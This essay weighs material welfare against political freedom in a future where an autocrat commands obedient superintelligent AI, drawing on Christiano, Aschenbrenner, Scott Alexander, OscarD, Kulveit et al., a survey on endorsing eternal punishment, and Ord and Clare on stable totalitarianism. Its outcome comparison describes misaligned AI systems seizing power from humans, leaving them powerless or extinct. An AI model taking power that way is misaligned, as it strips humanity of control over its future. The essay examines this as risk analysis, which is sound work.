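# Material welfare and political freedom in judging a future where an autocrat controls advanced AI

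## The question and the outcomes being compared

In an autocrat-controlled future, an unelected ruler or party commands superintelligent AI that does what it is told, and nobody can remove them from power. Superintelligent here means far better than the best human experts at nearly every mental task. No one has built such a system yet, though several companies are trying.

Suppose a ninety-year-old woman lives in a state like that. Machines do most of the work, and the government pays her more than a doctor earned in 2026. New medicines have kept her about as fit as she was at forty, and she can expect to live for many more decades. The state holds no elections, and she cannot publish criticism of the ruler or leave the country. Her grandchildren will live under the same ruler or his chosen successor.

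People who think about advanced AI disagree about how good life would be for someone ruled by an autocrat who controls it. They also disagree about whether she would be better or worse off than if AI had slipped out of human control altogether. The second disagreement bears on how much danger is worth accepting now to keep an autocrat from ever getting advanced AI.

### Whose aims an obedient AI serves

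The ruler's AI in this story is working properly. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", which is usually called intent alignment. This definition covers the AI's motives but not its competence. If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. An AI that knew everything about H would be a better assistant because it would make fewer such mistakes, but it would not be more aligned.

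H can be anyone. Christiano deliberately set aside the problem of working out which aims are right, because he wanted a name for the narrower problem of getting an AI to try. An AI that runs a free clinic for a charity can be intent-aligned, and so can one that finds and arrests a dictator's critics on the dictator's orders. (Some writers use "aligned" more broadly, for AI that shares human values, and by that test the dictator's AI might well fail. Christiano himself had used the phrase "the alignment problem" in that broader way before 2018.)

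The standard picture of misalignment, in which an AI is at odds with everybody, does not cover this case. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a stereotypical bad outcome in which an AI wants the world to hold a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. A dictator's obedient AI is at odds with everybody except him, so better intent alignment does not help the rest and may even hurt them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that autocrats have always needed human enforcers to carry out surveillance and repression, and that this need has limited their reach. A ruler whose machines reliably obey does not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire.

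### Two scores

One overall verdict on the woman's life hides most of what people disagree about, so it helps to keep two scores.

Material welfare covers ordinary people's living standards, health and length of life, including their income, housing, food, medical care and expected years of healthy life. Political freedom covers freedom of speech, movement and association, the ability to dissent safely, and a share in choosing and removing those who govern. Some events count under both. For example, a year in a prison camp takes away a person's liberty and usually damages their health. Neither category includes happiness or whether people mind how the state treats them.

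The freedom score has two parts. The first is everyday liberty, such as whether the woman can complain about the ruler to a neighbour, join a club the party doesn't run, or move to another city. The second is having a say over her rulers. She would notice the first, but she might go years without thinking about the second. A secure autocrat could grant a good deal of everyday liberty without giving her any say.

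In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) considers a future run by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and expects persecuted minorities to count for little in its overall value. He argues that they would be a small share of a vast future population, partly because the state might have assimilated them by force or left them out when it settled space. The arithmetic is right, but it means that a state can improve its average by having fewer of the people it mistreats, so the material score also needs a separate look at the worst off. OscarD takes a roughly utilitarian perspective and acknowledges that the picture looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake.

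### Four outcomes and a benchmark

The AI obeys someone in the two autocracies below, but no one in the two takeovers. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems act against their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power from humans.

**Light-touch autocracy.** People live comfortably and the police mostly leave them alone. OscarD reasons that a government polices speech and thought because it fears losing power. If everyone knows that a revolt cannot succeed, because tiny drones would incapacitate anyone who tried serious violence, the government can tolerate protests and rude jokes. It would still forbid rebellion, but it might forbid little else. But OscarD notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched, and he suspects that free speech adds little to a life if it can't change anything.

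**Repressive autocracy.** People live just as comfortably, but the state watches all of them. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes how this could work. Millions of robotic police would patrol, AI systems loyal to the dictator would assess each citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection would expose the disloyal. Coups and popular uprisings would no longer threaten the dictator because the army and police would be programmed to obey him. Aschenbrenner does not discuss citizens' living standards or life expectancy. But his scenario does not require them to be poor, and an automated economy could pay for both the police and the hospitals.

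Both autocracies involve lock-in, a state of affairs that no one can change from within once it is reached. Past dictatorships all ended or could have ended, as Aschenbrenner stresses, but these two would not have to end.

**Survival without power.** Misaligned AI systems take over but leave humans alive. How people would live depends on the systems' goals and how much those goals involve humans, so this outcome could score almost anywhere on material welfare. People might speak freely among themselves and even elect local officials, but they would have no say over anything that mattered to the systems' goals. In that respect everyone, including the would-be autocrat, would be in the same position as an autocrat's subjects.

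**Extinction.** Misaligned AI systems take over and every human dies, quickly or gradually. Scoring this outcome zero for material welfare or political freedom would be odd, because nobody is left to be poor or unfree. Everyone then alive loses the rest of their life, and all the lives that would have followed never happen. Moral theories differ greatly on how to count those future lives. Researchers also disagree about how many people a takeover would kill.

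The benchmark is the **free, aligned future**, in which AI does what its operators want and the operators answer to the people they affect, who can replace them. Living standards are at least as high as in either autocracy.

The comparison includes the benchmark because an autocracy can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. OscarD expects a CCP-led future to have fairly high average welfare but to miss most of the value it could have had. He thinks most moral progress of recent centuries began in the more liberal West, and that the best futures would need much more of it. The ninety-year-old's life might look like a great waste compared with the benchmark, even though it looks enviable compared with the life of a poor farmer today.

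| Outcome | Who holds power | Material welfare | Everyday liberty | Say over rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch autocracy | A ruler or party | High | Moderate or better | None |
| Repressive autocracy | A ruler or party | High for most | Very low | None |
| Survival without power | AI systems | Anywhere from comfortable to wretched | Unknown | None |
| Extinction | AI systems | No one left | No one left | No one left |
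| Free, aligned future | People, through institutions they can change | High | High | Real |

The high material scores for the two autocracies are assumptions. A ruler with superintelligence could keep the wealth for himself and let everyone else go hungry. That outcome would be bad both materially and politically, so it is easier to judge, but any estimate of how an autocrat-controlled future would turn out has to include the chance of it. The blogger Scott Alexander is among those who think ordinary people would live well.

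### Why the ranking matters

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had written down why an American AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) would be better than a Chinese one. Tomás B. thought prominent people in the field seemed to treat this as an axiom. The post doubted that national competition was a sensible way to think about AGI, but assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it. Tomás B. was a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system.

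The replies show why the two scores need separating. Several people answered in terms of political freedom, arguing that someone who tried to grab power with an early AGI would meet more resistance in the United States because it has courts, a free press and voters who can influence the government. One commenter answered in terms of material welfare, predicting that China would share the wealth more fairly, and judged fair distribution "at least 100x more important" than American free speech. Another disputed the prediction because Xi Jinping has spoken against what he calls "welfarism", and added that American voters would get a few chances to change direction before anything became permanent. That last remark treats political freedom as a means to material welfare, which differs from the claim that freedom is good in itself. One participant doubted the whole exercise because neither the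 Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers covers agents with godlike power.

The assumption that Tomás B. questioned is influential in policy. Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, even over a rival's nuclear weapons. A dictator with that advantage could make his rule permanent at home and impose his will abroad, so Aschenbrenner concludes that the democracies have to get there first. He says he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a world that can still find out and correct its errors, so his argument does not rest on the superiority of Western values. Anthropic argued in May 2026 for tighter controls on chip exports, aiming for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*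 (2026). Anthropic sells AI and gains from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully. However, Amodei also named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three American companies led in AI, dozens of Chinese firms were building competitive models, and commentators were debating whether to measure the gap in weeks or months.

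Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both say that a comfortable lead also lowers the risk of AI takeover, because a developer who is well ahead has time to slow down and check its systems, while one with a rival two months behind does not. Neither therefore presents this as a choice between autocracy and takeover. If they are right, and the lead is used for safety, nobody has to rank the two outcomes. The ranking matters when the two aims conflict, for example when a company could run another three months of tests but would lose its lead by doing so. A government that thinks autocratic dominance is nearly as bad as extinction will be inclined to skip the tests, while one that expects the ninety-year-old to have a decent life will not. How much risk each view would justify can be calculated.

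In the same discussions, one reply to Tomás B. pointed out that hardly anyone chooses between AGI in America and AGI in China; a more realistic choice is whether China gets there three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. An American victory is also not the same as the benchmark. Another commenter expected both governments to take over their countries' AI projects as the technology approached superintelligence. If a president then used obedient AI to stay in office permanently, an autocrat would control advanced AI in the United States too.

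### What makes a life go well

The commenter who valued fair distribution a hundred times more than free speech was proposing an exchange rate between the two scores. Philosophers argue about such rates using theories of wellbeing, which are accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant rather than painful. According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if well informed. On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or autonomy, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which measures a person's condition by what they are really able to do and be.

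Non-domination is a theory of freedom rather than of wellbeing. It holds that people are free only if no one has unchecked power over them, including power that the holder never uses. By that standard, the woman of ninety is unfree even if the police never interfere with her.

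## The view that ordinary people would live well under an autocrat with superintelligence

Scott Alexander made the optimistic case in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who oppose any slowdown in AI because China might then win the race. If AI resembles electricity or the car, he argued, there is nothing to win, because whoever comes second soon catches up. A lead matters only if AI improves itself so fast that a six-month head start gives the leader fusion power and starships overnight, and he thinks an AI changing that quickly would almost certainly stop doing what its makers want. Even in the unlikely case that it still obeyed someone, he finds it hard to care very much who that would be.

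Alexander starts from the camps in Xinjiang. He says Xi Jinping locked up Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, out of fear that they would rise up against the government in Beijing. A ruler who commands superintelligence has no uprising to fear, so he has no use for camps. He also has more wealth than he could ever need. Alexander pictures people asking an AI for a private utopia and getting one, with enough star systems for everybody. As long as the ruler isn't a sadist, he can let people enjoy all this and enforce a few rules against violence.

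Alexander admits that the clause about sadism is "doing a lot of work", and he also wants a ruler who will listen to a superintelligent adviser. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all clear that low bar. Some quarrels would survive, such as when people may have children and who gets the closest stars, and he would let the National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter settle them. His conclusion is comparative: swapping one of these for another matters too little to justify lowering humanity's chance of surviving. (He also warns at the top that he doesn't work on AI policy and that the people who do have thought about these scenarios in more depth.)

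The claims about revolt and surplus are independent. The first explains why a secure ruler would stop hurting people, and the second explains why he would let them be rich.

OscarD reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously, and adds a reason to expect the economy to work. Centrally planned economies have innovated more slowly than liberal democracies, partly because no planner could gather what millions of buyers and sellers know, but a superintelligence might be able to. OscarD doubts that such planning would be fully efficient, but he expects it to avoid anything like the Great Leap Forward, the industrial campaign under Mao that ended in mass famine. His tentative estimate of fairly high average welfare therefore rests on what he expects to happen to persecution, censorship and planning. But the estimate depends most on the party passing the wealth on to the public, and none of these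 expectations bears on whether it would.

Joseph Chu, commenting on the essay, argued that because the party is still communist in name, it would be more likely than American companies to spread the benefits if it ever had a real chance of making communism work. In the American case, he said, the owners of the AI companies might end up with everything, and everyone else would live on a basic income that the owners could withdraw. Chu conceded that the party might keep the benefits for itself, which would produce the same feudalism, run by the state.

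The commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* who ranked fair distribution far above free speech had similar reasons. This commenter said that American productivity gains had gone to the very rich for about fifty years while workers' wages stagnated, and that China had its capitalists under control. The commenter admitted to not knowing much about Xi's administration, but assumed that it was less corrupt and cared more about its people.

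Some forum writers argue that dissent matters only because it can lead to reforms, and reforms matter only because they improve lives. On this view, dissent has little value once an obedient AI has improved everyone's life. That follows if welfare is all that counts, but the argument depends on the government wanting its people to do well, and it leaves them with no remedy if the government changes its mind.

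### What sharing would cost

Alexander gives no figures, but it's easy to check whether sharing would really be almost free. Suppose a ruler who controls the whole world economy pays each of 8 billion people $50,000 a year. The bill comes to $400 trillion. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion. (The figure of about $110 trillion that people often quote is the IMF's for 2024, as Statistics Times (2024) reported.) So today the payment would cost more than three times everything the world produces. The share falls as the economy grows:

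share of output = (people × payment) ÷ (growth factor × $123.6 trillion)

| Economy relative to 2026 | World output | Share needed to pay 8 billion people $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | $123.6 trillion | 324% |
| 10 times | $1,236 trillion | 32% |
| 100 times | $12,360 trillion | 3.2% |
| 1,000 times | $123,600 trillion | 0.3% |

The argument therefore depends on enormous growth. In an economy ten times today's, the ruler would have to give up about a third of everything, which is a lot to ask of someone nobody can remove. In an economy 100 times today's, he would keep nearly 97%. A ruler who cared only about China's 1.4 billion people could provide for them with about 0.6% of that larger economy. Including the rest of humanity would take less than three percentage points more, so expense would be a poor excuse for leaving foreigners out.

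The calculation assumes that $50,000 will still buy what it buys now and that the population will stay stable, and either assumption could fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. A ruler could get round this by handing out homes and electricity directly, but these would still be scarce. If the population grew a hundredfold along with output, the cost would return to 324% of output, so Alexander's remaining question about who may have children matters a good deal.

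An economy 100 times the size of today's would produce about $1.5 million a year for each of 8 billion people. A ruler who gave each person $50,000 a year would be holding back all but about a thirtieth of that, but each person would still be richer than most people alive in 2026.

A ruler who shares his wealth may lose more than money. David Althaus, a researcher who works on risks from fanatical and malevolent leaders, agrees that contests over status could become more common as scarcity declines. He adds that people may then disagree less about how to create jobs and more about basic values. Growth can't give everyone higher status than everyone else. Even if he never notices the expense, a ruler who enjoys being far above his subjects gives up some of that advantage when he makes them comfortable.

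### Workers, soldiers and taxpayers

Most rulers who have shared wealth had something to gain by it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their people fairly well because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needed skilled workers built schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Autocrats faced some of the same pressure because they needed human enforcers and feared coups. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan within two generations.

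AI could remove each of these needs. If machines do most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and loses little when its citizens are sick or badly educated. If machines also do the policing and fighting, the government no longer has to keep its soldiers and their families content. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a slow drift in which nobody plots anything and perhaps nobody ends up in charge. An autocrat may well want good things for his people, but they have no more bargaining power than they would under that drift, because he can run the country without them.

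The closest precedents are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes on their people's work. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared two of them, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats Sultan Qaboos and Teodoro Obiang, respectively, took power, and both later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, public services spread quickly under Qaboos, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, while Obiang's circle kept most of the money and most of the population stayed poor.

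So two autocrats whose countries had similar incomes per head used the money very differently. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is a problem for Alexander's view. They argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise tend to enrich themselves and a small coalition. Qaboos came to power during an armed rebellion in the south of Oman. If this is right, fear of revolt has led autocrats to build clinics as well as prison camps. Superintelligence would remove that fear, and so remove one of the main reasons autocrats have had for looking after people who could never vote for them.

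An optimist can reply that oil money was never plentiful enough to test the idea. At $8,000 a head, a ruler's relatives and generals will fight over the money, but at $1.5 million a head they might run out of things to want. Poor states also lack competent officials, so even a well-meaning ruler may struggle to get vaccines to a village, whereas a ruler with superintelligence would only have to give the order. I think the point about competence is good. The point about greed is weaker, because keeping small children alive is cheap compared with an oil fortune, and Obiang's government still did far less of it than Qaboos's.

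A secure ruler therefore has little self-interested reason to share, so ordinary people's welfare would depend mostly on his goodwill. He might not need much of it. If he cares about his subjects even slightly and can make them all comfortable for 3% of output, he has no obvious reason to refuse. But the forecast that they would live well now depends on the character of one person or a small committee, and no longer on the needs of whole states.

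Generous payments would also give the autocrat power over the people who receive them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state gains leverage over citizens when they live on its money instead of paying taxes to it. The government could stop a ninety-year-old woman's income whenever it liked, and she would have no job to fall back on. A ruler who never sent anyone to prison could still keep people quiet by reminding them that he could stop their income.

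### "Common prosperity" and "welfarism"

So much depends on the autocrat's goodwill that the stated plans of an actual candidate, Xi Jinping, are relevant here. In an August 2021 speech on "common prosperity", published in English as *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), he called for everyone to have fair access to basic public services by 2035, and for the gaps in income and consumption to narrow to an "appropriate range" by the middle of the century. He also promised larger basic pensions, more subsidised housing and tighter control of very high incomes.

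The campaign involved crackdowns on technology companies and private tutoring, as the American radio station WKZO reported, and the news site Quartz described large technology firms scrambling to pledge billions of dollars to charity. A party that can do this to its billionaires could presumably stop a few company owners from keeping all the proceeds of AI, which supports part of Chu's argument. But taking money from the rich doesn't guarantee that ordinary people will get it.

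In the same speech, Xi told officials to "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". He said this should hold even when China is more developed and the state has more money. He added that the government should concentrate on basic needs because it "cannot take on everything". China Daily (2021), a state-owned newspaper, likewise argued that common prosperity does not mean a welfare state, because welfare makes people unwilling to work and raises taxes on everyone else.

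These objections may no longer apply once superintelligence exists. Idleness hurts a country that needs workers, and high taxes hurt businesses short of money. If machines did nearly all the work, Xi could drop both worries without contradicting himself. He was also presumably thinking of a China a few times richer, not one where each citizen's share of output would be over a million dollars.

But some of Xi's reasons for sharing would disappear too. In the speech, he presents higher incomes and better education as ways to make workers more productive, and shared prosperity as a way to keep society stable and strengthen the foundations of the party's long-term rule. A party with obedient superintelligence would need neither productive workers nor a contented public. Xi also says that prosperity for all is an essential requirement of socialism, and that reason for sharing would remain. But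 he believes that people achieve a happy life through hard work, which might make him reluctant to pay them for doing nothing even when he could easily afford it. I don't see how to tell from the speech which belief would matter more to him.

Xi's other policies are about as inconclusive. One long reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* says Xi sincerely believes in parts of the socialist ideal, and cites his campaigns against corruption and extreme poverty. The writer also notes that in recessions Xi has preferred subsidising industries such as aerospace and nuclear power to helping households buy things, and that he tells young people to "eat bitterness" because hardship builds character. The writer thought AI wealth might soften this attitude but might not. OscarD says in a footnote that the party doesn't value individuals much, which is in some tension with his expectation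 that individuals would do well.

Critics of the American side of the race often answer that the United States also shares its wealth poorly. By Voronoi's figures, it will produce over $31.8 trillion in 2026, or more than $90,000 per person, but Althaus describes it as highly unequal, with much weaker safety nets than most other liberal democracies. If current habits are the best guide to what a country would do with AI wealth, the American record gives little reason to expect broad sharing either.

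Paying every American $50,000 would take more than half of national output, so Congress's failure to do it doesn't show how a government would behave if the payments took only 3%. But lifting every American out of poverty would cost far less, and tens of millions are still poor. National wealth evidently isn't shared automatically, even where people can vote to share it. This is a reason not to assume that an American autocrat would be generous, but it doesn't make the Chinese one any more generous. Showing that the two were equally likely to share wouldn't give any reason to think that ordinary people would live well under either.

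### Rulers who would fail Alexander's test

If an autocrat with superintelligence needs only a slight interest in other people's happiness to produce a great deal of it, then one with a slight interest in their suffering could cause a great deal of that too. Alexander's condition about sadism is meant to address this risk, and he thinks the people who would fail it are far from the cutting edge of AI.

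In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Clare Harris and their co-authors are less sure. They worry about sadists, but at least as much about people who believe that their enemies deserve to suffer. They point to the Nazi concentration camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. They argue that deterrence, interrogation and social control explain part of what happened there, but that the suffering often seems to have gone beyond what those purposes required. If so, fear of revolt was not the only reason for the camps, and a ruler who had no revolt to fear might still run camps like them.

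They also ran a survey on how many people want extreme punishment. The survey came up in this debate after the computer scientist Wei Dai commented on OscarD's essay in October 2025. Dai said he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, despite his family's history with it. One of his reasons was that belief in eternal divine punishment is much more common in the West, and he didn't want people who believed in it to have the power to carry it out. Althaus replied in February 2026 that, based on the survey's figures, this concern counted against China instead.

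Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the 1,084 who met their quality criteria. One item asked whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Respondents counted as endorsers only if they agreed with this, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the statement was about personally building such a system, the ranges were 7–11% and 16–23%.

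Wei Dai doubted the data because the supplementary tables showed that a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. He suspected that the results had been mixed up or that people had answered at random. Althaus explained that this table covered almost everyone, including participants who had failed attention checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of Chinese respondents gave a figure of 10% or more. Dai replied that such a large drop suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful on average, so even the filtered answers might be noisier than the American and British ones.

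Harris replied that someone clicking at random would rarely count as an endorser, since "Forever" was the last of 11 options and the answers to several questions had to be consistent. The share of endorsers also stayed about the same when the researchers included the participants they had excluded. This addresses random clicking, but a careless participant who chose the highest option every time would still count as an endorser. The researchers warn that people answer abstract questions like these unreliably, that online samples don't represent whole countries, that translations may differ in meaning, and that paid participants hurry.

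I would not put much weight on the gap between China and the United States, but the overall result is harder to dismiss. OscarD, who found it troubling, thought the rates were well above the "lizardman constant", a joking name for the few per cent of people who will agree with anything in a poll, including that lizard people run the world. Even if the true rates were a third of those reported, millions of people in each of the larger countries would hold the view.

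Most of those people will never hold power, and telling a pollster they would create a hell is very different from creating one. Alexander's argument depends on who ends up with power. Althaus and co-authors think fanatics have an advantage in violent seizures of power because they want total victory and have fewer scruples about how they get it. They also found that wanting to create hell was only weakly correlated with sadism (0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A ruler who took no pleasure in pain could therefore pass Alexander's test and still have people tortured because he thought justice required it.

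In one survey, more than half of the respondents who remained after exclusions said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. One percent of 8 billion people is 80 million. A ruler who agreed could inflict that pain on them while making the other 99% rich and healthy, and an estimate of average material welfare would hardly reflect their suffering.

Alexander's judgement that Xi, Biden and Zuckerberg would all pass may well be right, but it covers only three people. The first ruler of a regime that nobody can remove will have successors, unless he uses the new medicine to stay alive indefinitely. Suppose, for illustration, that each new ruler has a 5% chance of being someone who would use the machinery to hurt people. By the fourteenth succession, at least one such person will more likely than not have taken over, and his subjects could not remove him.

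## The view that permanent loss of freedom would be a catastrophe even amid plenty

Many writers think it would be a catastrophe if people permanently lost the power to remove their rulers, even if no ruler was ever cruel and everyone stayed rich. They give several reasons, and a person can accept some without the others. Freedom may protect people's prosperity, and it may help a society fix its mistakes. Losing it may be especially bad because nobody could ever get it back. Ruling people who have no say may also wrong them, however well they live. A ruler who was certain to stay generous and wise would settle the worries about prosperity and mistakes, but his subjects would still have no say.

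### Comforts that last as long as the ruler wishes

An autocrat could stop the ninety-year-old woman's income at will, whereas a democratic government that wanted to do so would have to get past judges, reporters and voters.

Rulers can stay in power even when their subjects' lives get worse. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), points out that communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good and new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the loss of lives and wealth that the old policies caused.

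Even a ruler who means to be generous has trouble proving it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, discusses this problem using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, a rich elite sets the taxes and a poor majority can revolt. When a revolt looks likely to succeed, the elite would rather share its money than fight. But the poor know that the elite can take the money back once the danger passes, so they revolt despite any promise to keep sharing. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem, because the median voter then sets taxes, and changing that would take a coup or very broad agreement.

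In this model the elite gives up power because it fears something worse. Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special reason to share if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but doubt that it will. New technology might give ordinary citizens terrible weapons, and the AI systems guarding the state might have goals of their own and want a share of the wealth. Neither possibility helps the woman of ninety, whose ruler has obedient AI that can presumably keep such weapons from her neighbours. Their argument is stronger for countries that are still democracies when advanced AI arrives. If one company owned all the AI labour there, they argue, a majority could simply vote to tax the company heavily or take it over.

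Superintelligence might offer a substitute for elections. A ruler could order his AI to pay everyone forever and to disregard any later order to stop. His subjects would have only his word if he could still cancel the arrangement. They would be secure if he couldn't, but he would have given up part of his power, and an autocrat who did the same for arrests and censorship would be on his way to becoming a constitutional monarch. Elections may therefore not be the only way to protect people's material comforts, but any other way would also have to limit the ruler's power.

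The force of this argument depends on how likely the autocrat is to change his mind. If the chance that he cuts off the woman's income is 1 in 500 each year, she has about a 15% chance of losing it over 80 years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 50,000, her risk over the same period is under 0.2%, and she might well face a bigger risk in a democracy, where governments also cut pensions.

### Whether an adviser could replace elections

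Goldstein and Salib also argue that democracies are better at providing public goods such as roads, education and scientific discoveries, which benefit everyone at once. They rely on selectorate theory, which holds that leaders want to stay in power and spend whatever it takes to keep the support of the people they depend on.

Suppose the leader of a country of ten million people has $1 billion to spend. If he spends it on cleaning the air, every resident gets a benefit worth $500. If he needs only 1,000 generals to stay in office, he can instead give each of them $1 million, which they will much prefer to clean air. But if he needs five million voters, the same money comes to $200 each, so clean air wins more support.

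A ruler whose machines do the fighting needs neither generals nor voters. Under the theory, he then has no reason to clean the air, though he also has no reason to waste money on generals. A superintelligent adviser could tell him exactly how much good clean air would do, but he would still have to care about that good to act on the advice.

An adviser looks more promising as a way to catch mistakes. Goldstein and Salib, following the philosopher Karl Popper and others, say that voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed if they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in future, when societies will have a wider range of paths open to them and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy going for longer.

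Autocracies have often missed disasters because nobody dared to report them. Caplan says that pointing out a looming disaster comes close to dissent, which comes close to disloyalty. An AI system that can't be threatened with prison could report a failed harvest the day it happened, without relying on village officials who might lie. Goldstein and Salib concede that one standard argument for democracy, that voting pools what many people know, will weaken as technology makes predictions more accurate.

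Still, a ruler can ignore his adviser. Stalin had overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade and ignored it. A ruler could also have an AI adviser retrained until it told him what he wanted to hear.

An AI adviser would be least useful when the ruler's goal is itself the mistake. If he wants a minority to give up its language, an intent-aligned AI will help him do it. It might tell him truthfully that he would regret the policy if he thought about it longer, and he might listen. But he isn't the one harmed, and the people who are can't remove him. Democracies make mistakes of this kind too. The United States held elections for more than seventy years before it abolished slavery, and abolition took a civil war. But enslaved people had no vote, so this is also an example of what can happen to people who are harmed by a policy and have no say in it.

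Goldstein and Salib illustrate the bet on good rulers with numbers. In their example, a small group with sound morals could seize power, end democracy and steer society towards a future worth 50% of the best physically possible one, while a liberal society would certainly reach 45%. If the seizure has a 20% chance of working, its expected value is only 10%. It would need a 90% chance to break even. This calculation assumes a failed seizure is worth nothing, but someone who expects most autocracies to be comfortable would dispute that. If a failure were worth 30%, the seizure's expected value would be 34%, still below 45%.

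Goldstein and Salib defend liberal institutions as the ones most likely to produce good results. Someone could therefore accept their whole method and still choose a particular autocrat, if convinced that the autocrat's record and adviser were good enough to produce better results.

### Permanence

Past autocracies left later generations a chance to put things right. The philosopher Toby Ord counts the permanent loss of that chance among the worst things that could happen to humanity. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, nobody wants an undesired dystopia,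 only some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Totalitarian states are the usual example of an enforced dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord spoke of "a world in chains", in which a global regime had forced people into extremely constrained lives.

Caplan asks what would let such a regime last. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century mostly softened or collapsed when power passed to new leaders, who could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. The leaders of a regime that covered the whole world would have no freer countries to envy. Life extension would also help the regime last, because a leader who stayed in peak condition would rarely or never need a successor. Caplan thinks better surveillance would matter less, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept the public afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and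 closet sceptics inside the party were a greater danger to the regime.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare updated this picture for AI. A dictator could put AI systems in charge of the army and police, order them to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and have them use error correction to stop those goals from drifting. Clare thinks being stuck under such a regime could be as bad as extinction, or worse.

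He estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. The result is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. Raising the first number to 75% would give 0.9%. David Althaus, replying to Clare, cited a far lower estimate from the article, about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a copy of the article posted for discussion, says the charity had already revised it in response to feedback, which may explain the difference.

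Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that comes to about 0.5% a century, close to Clare's figure, but the two have different causes in mind. Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to take over the world. He was more worried about countries merging, and raised his estimate to 25% if only one country were left.

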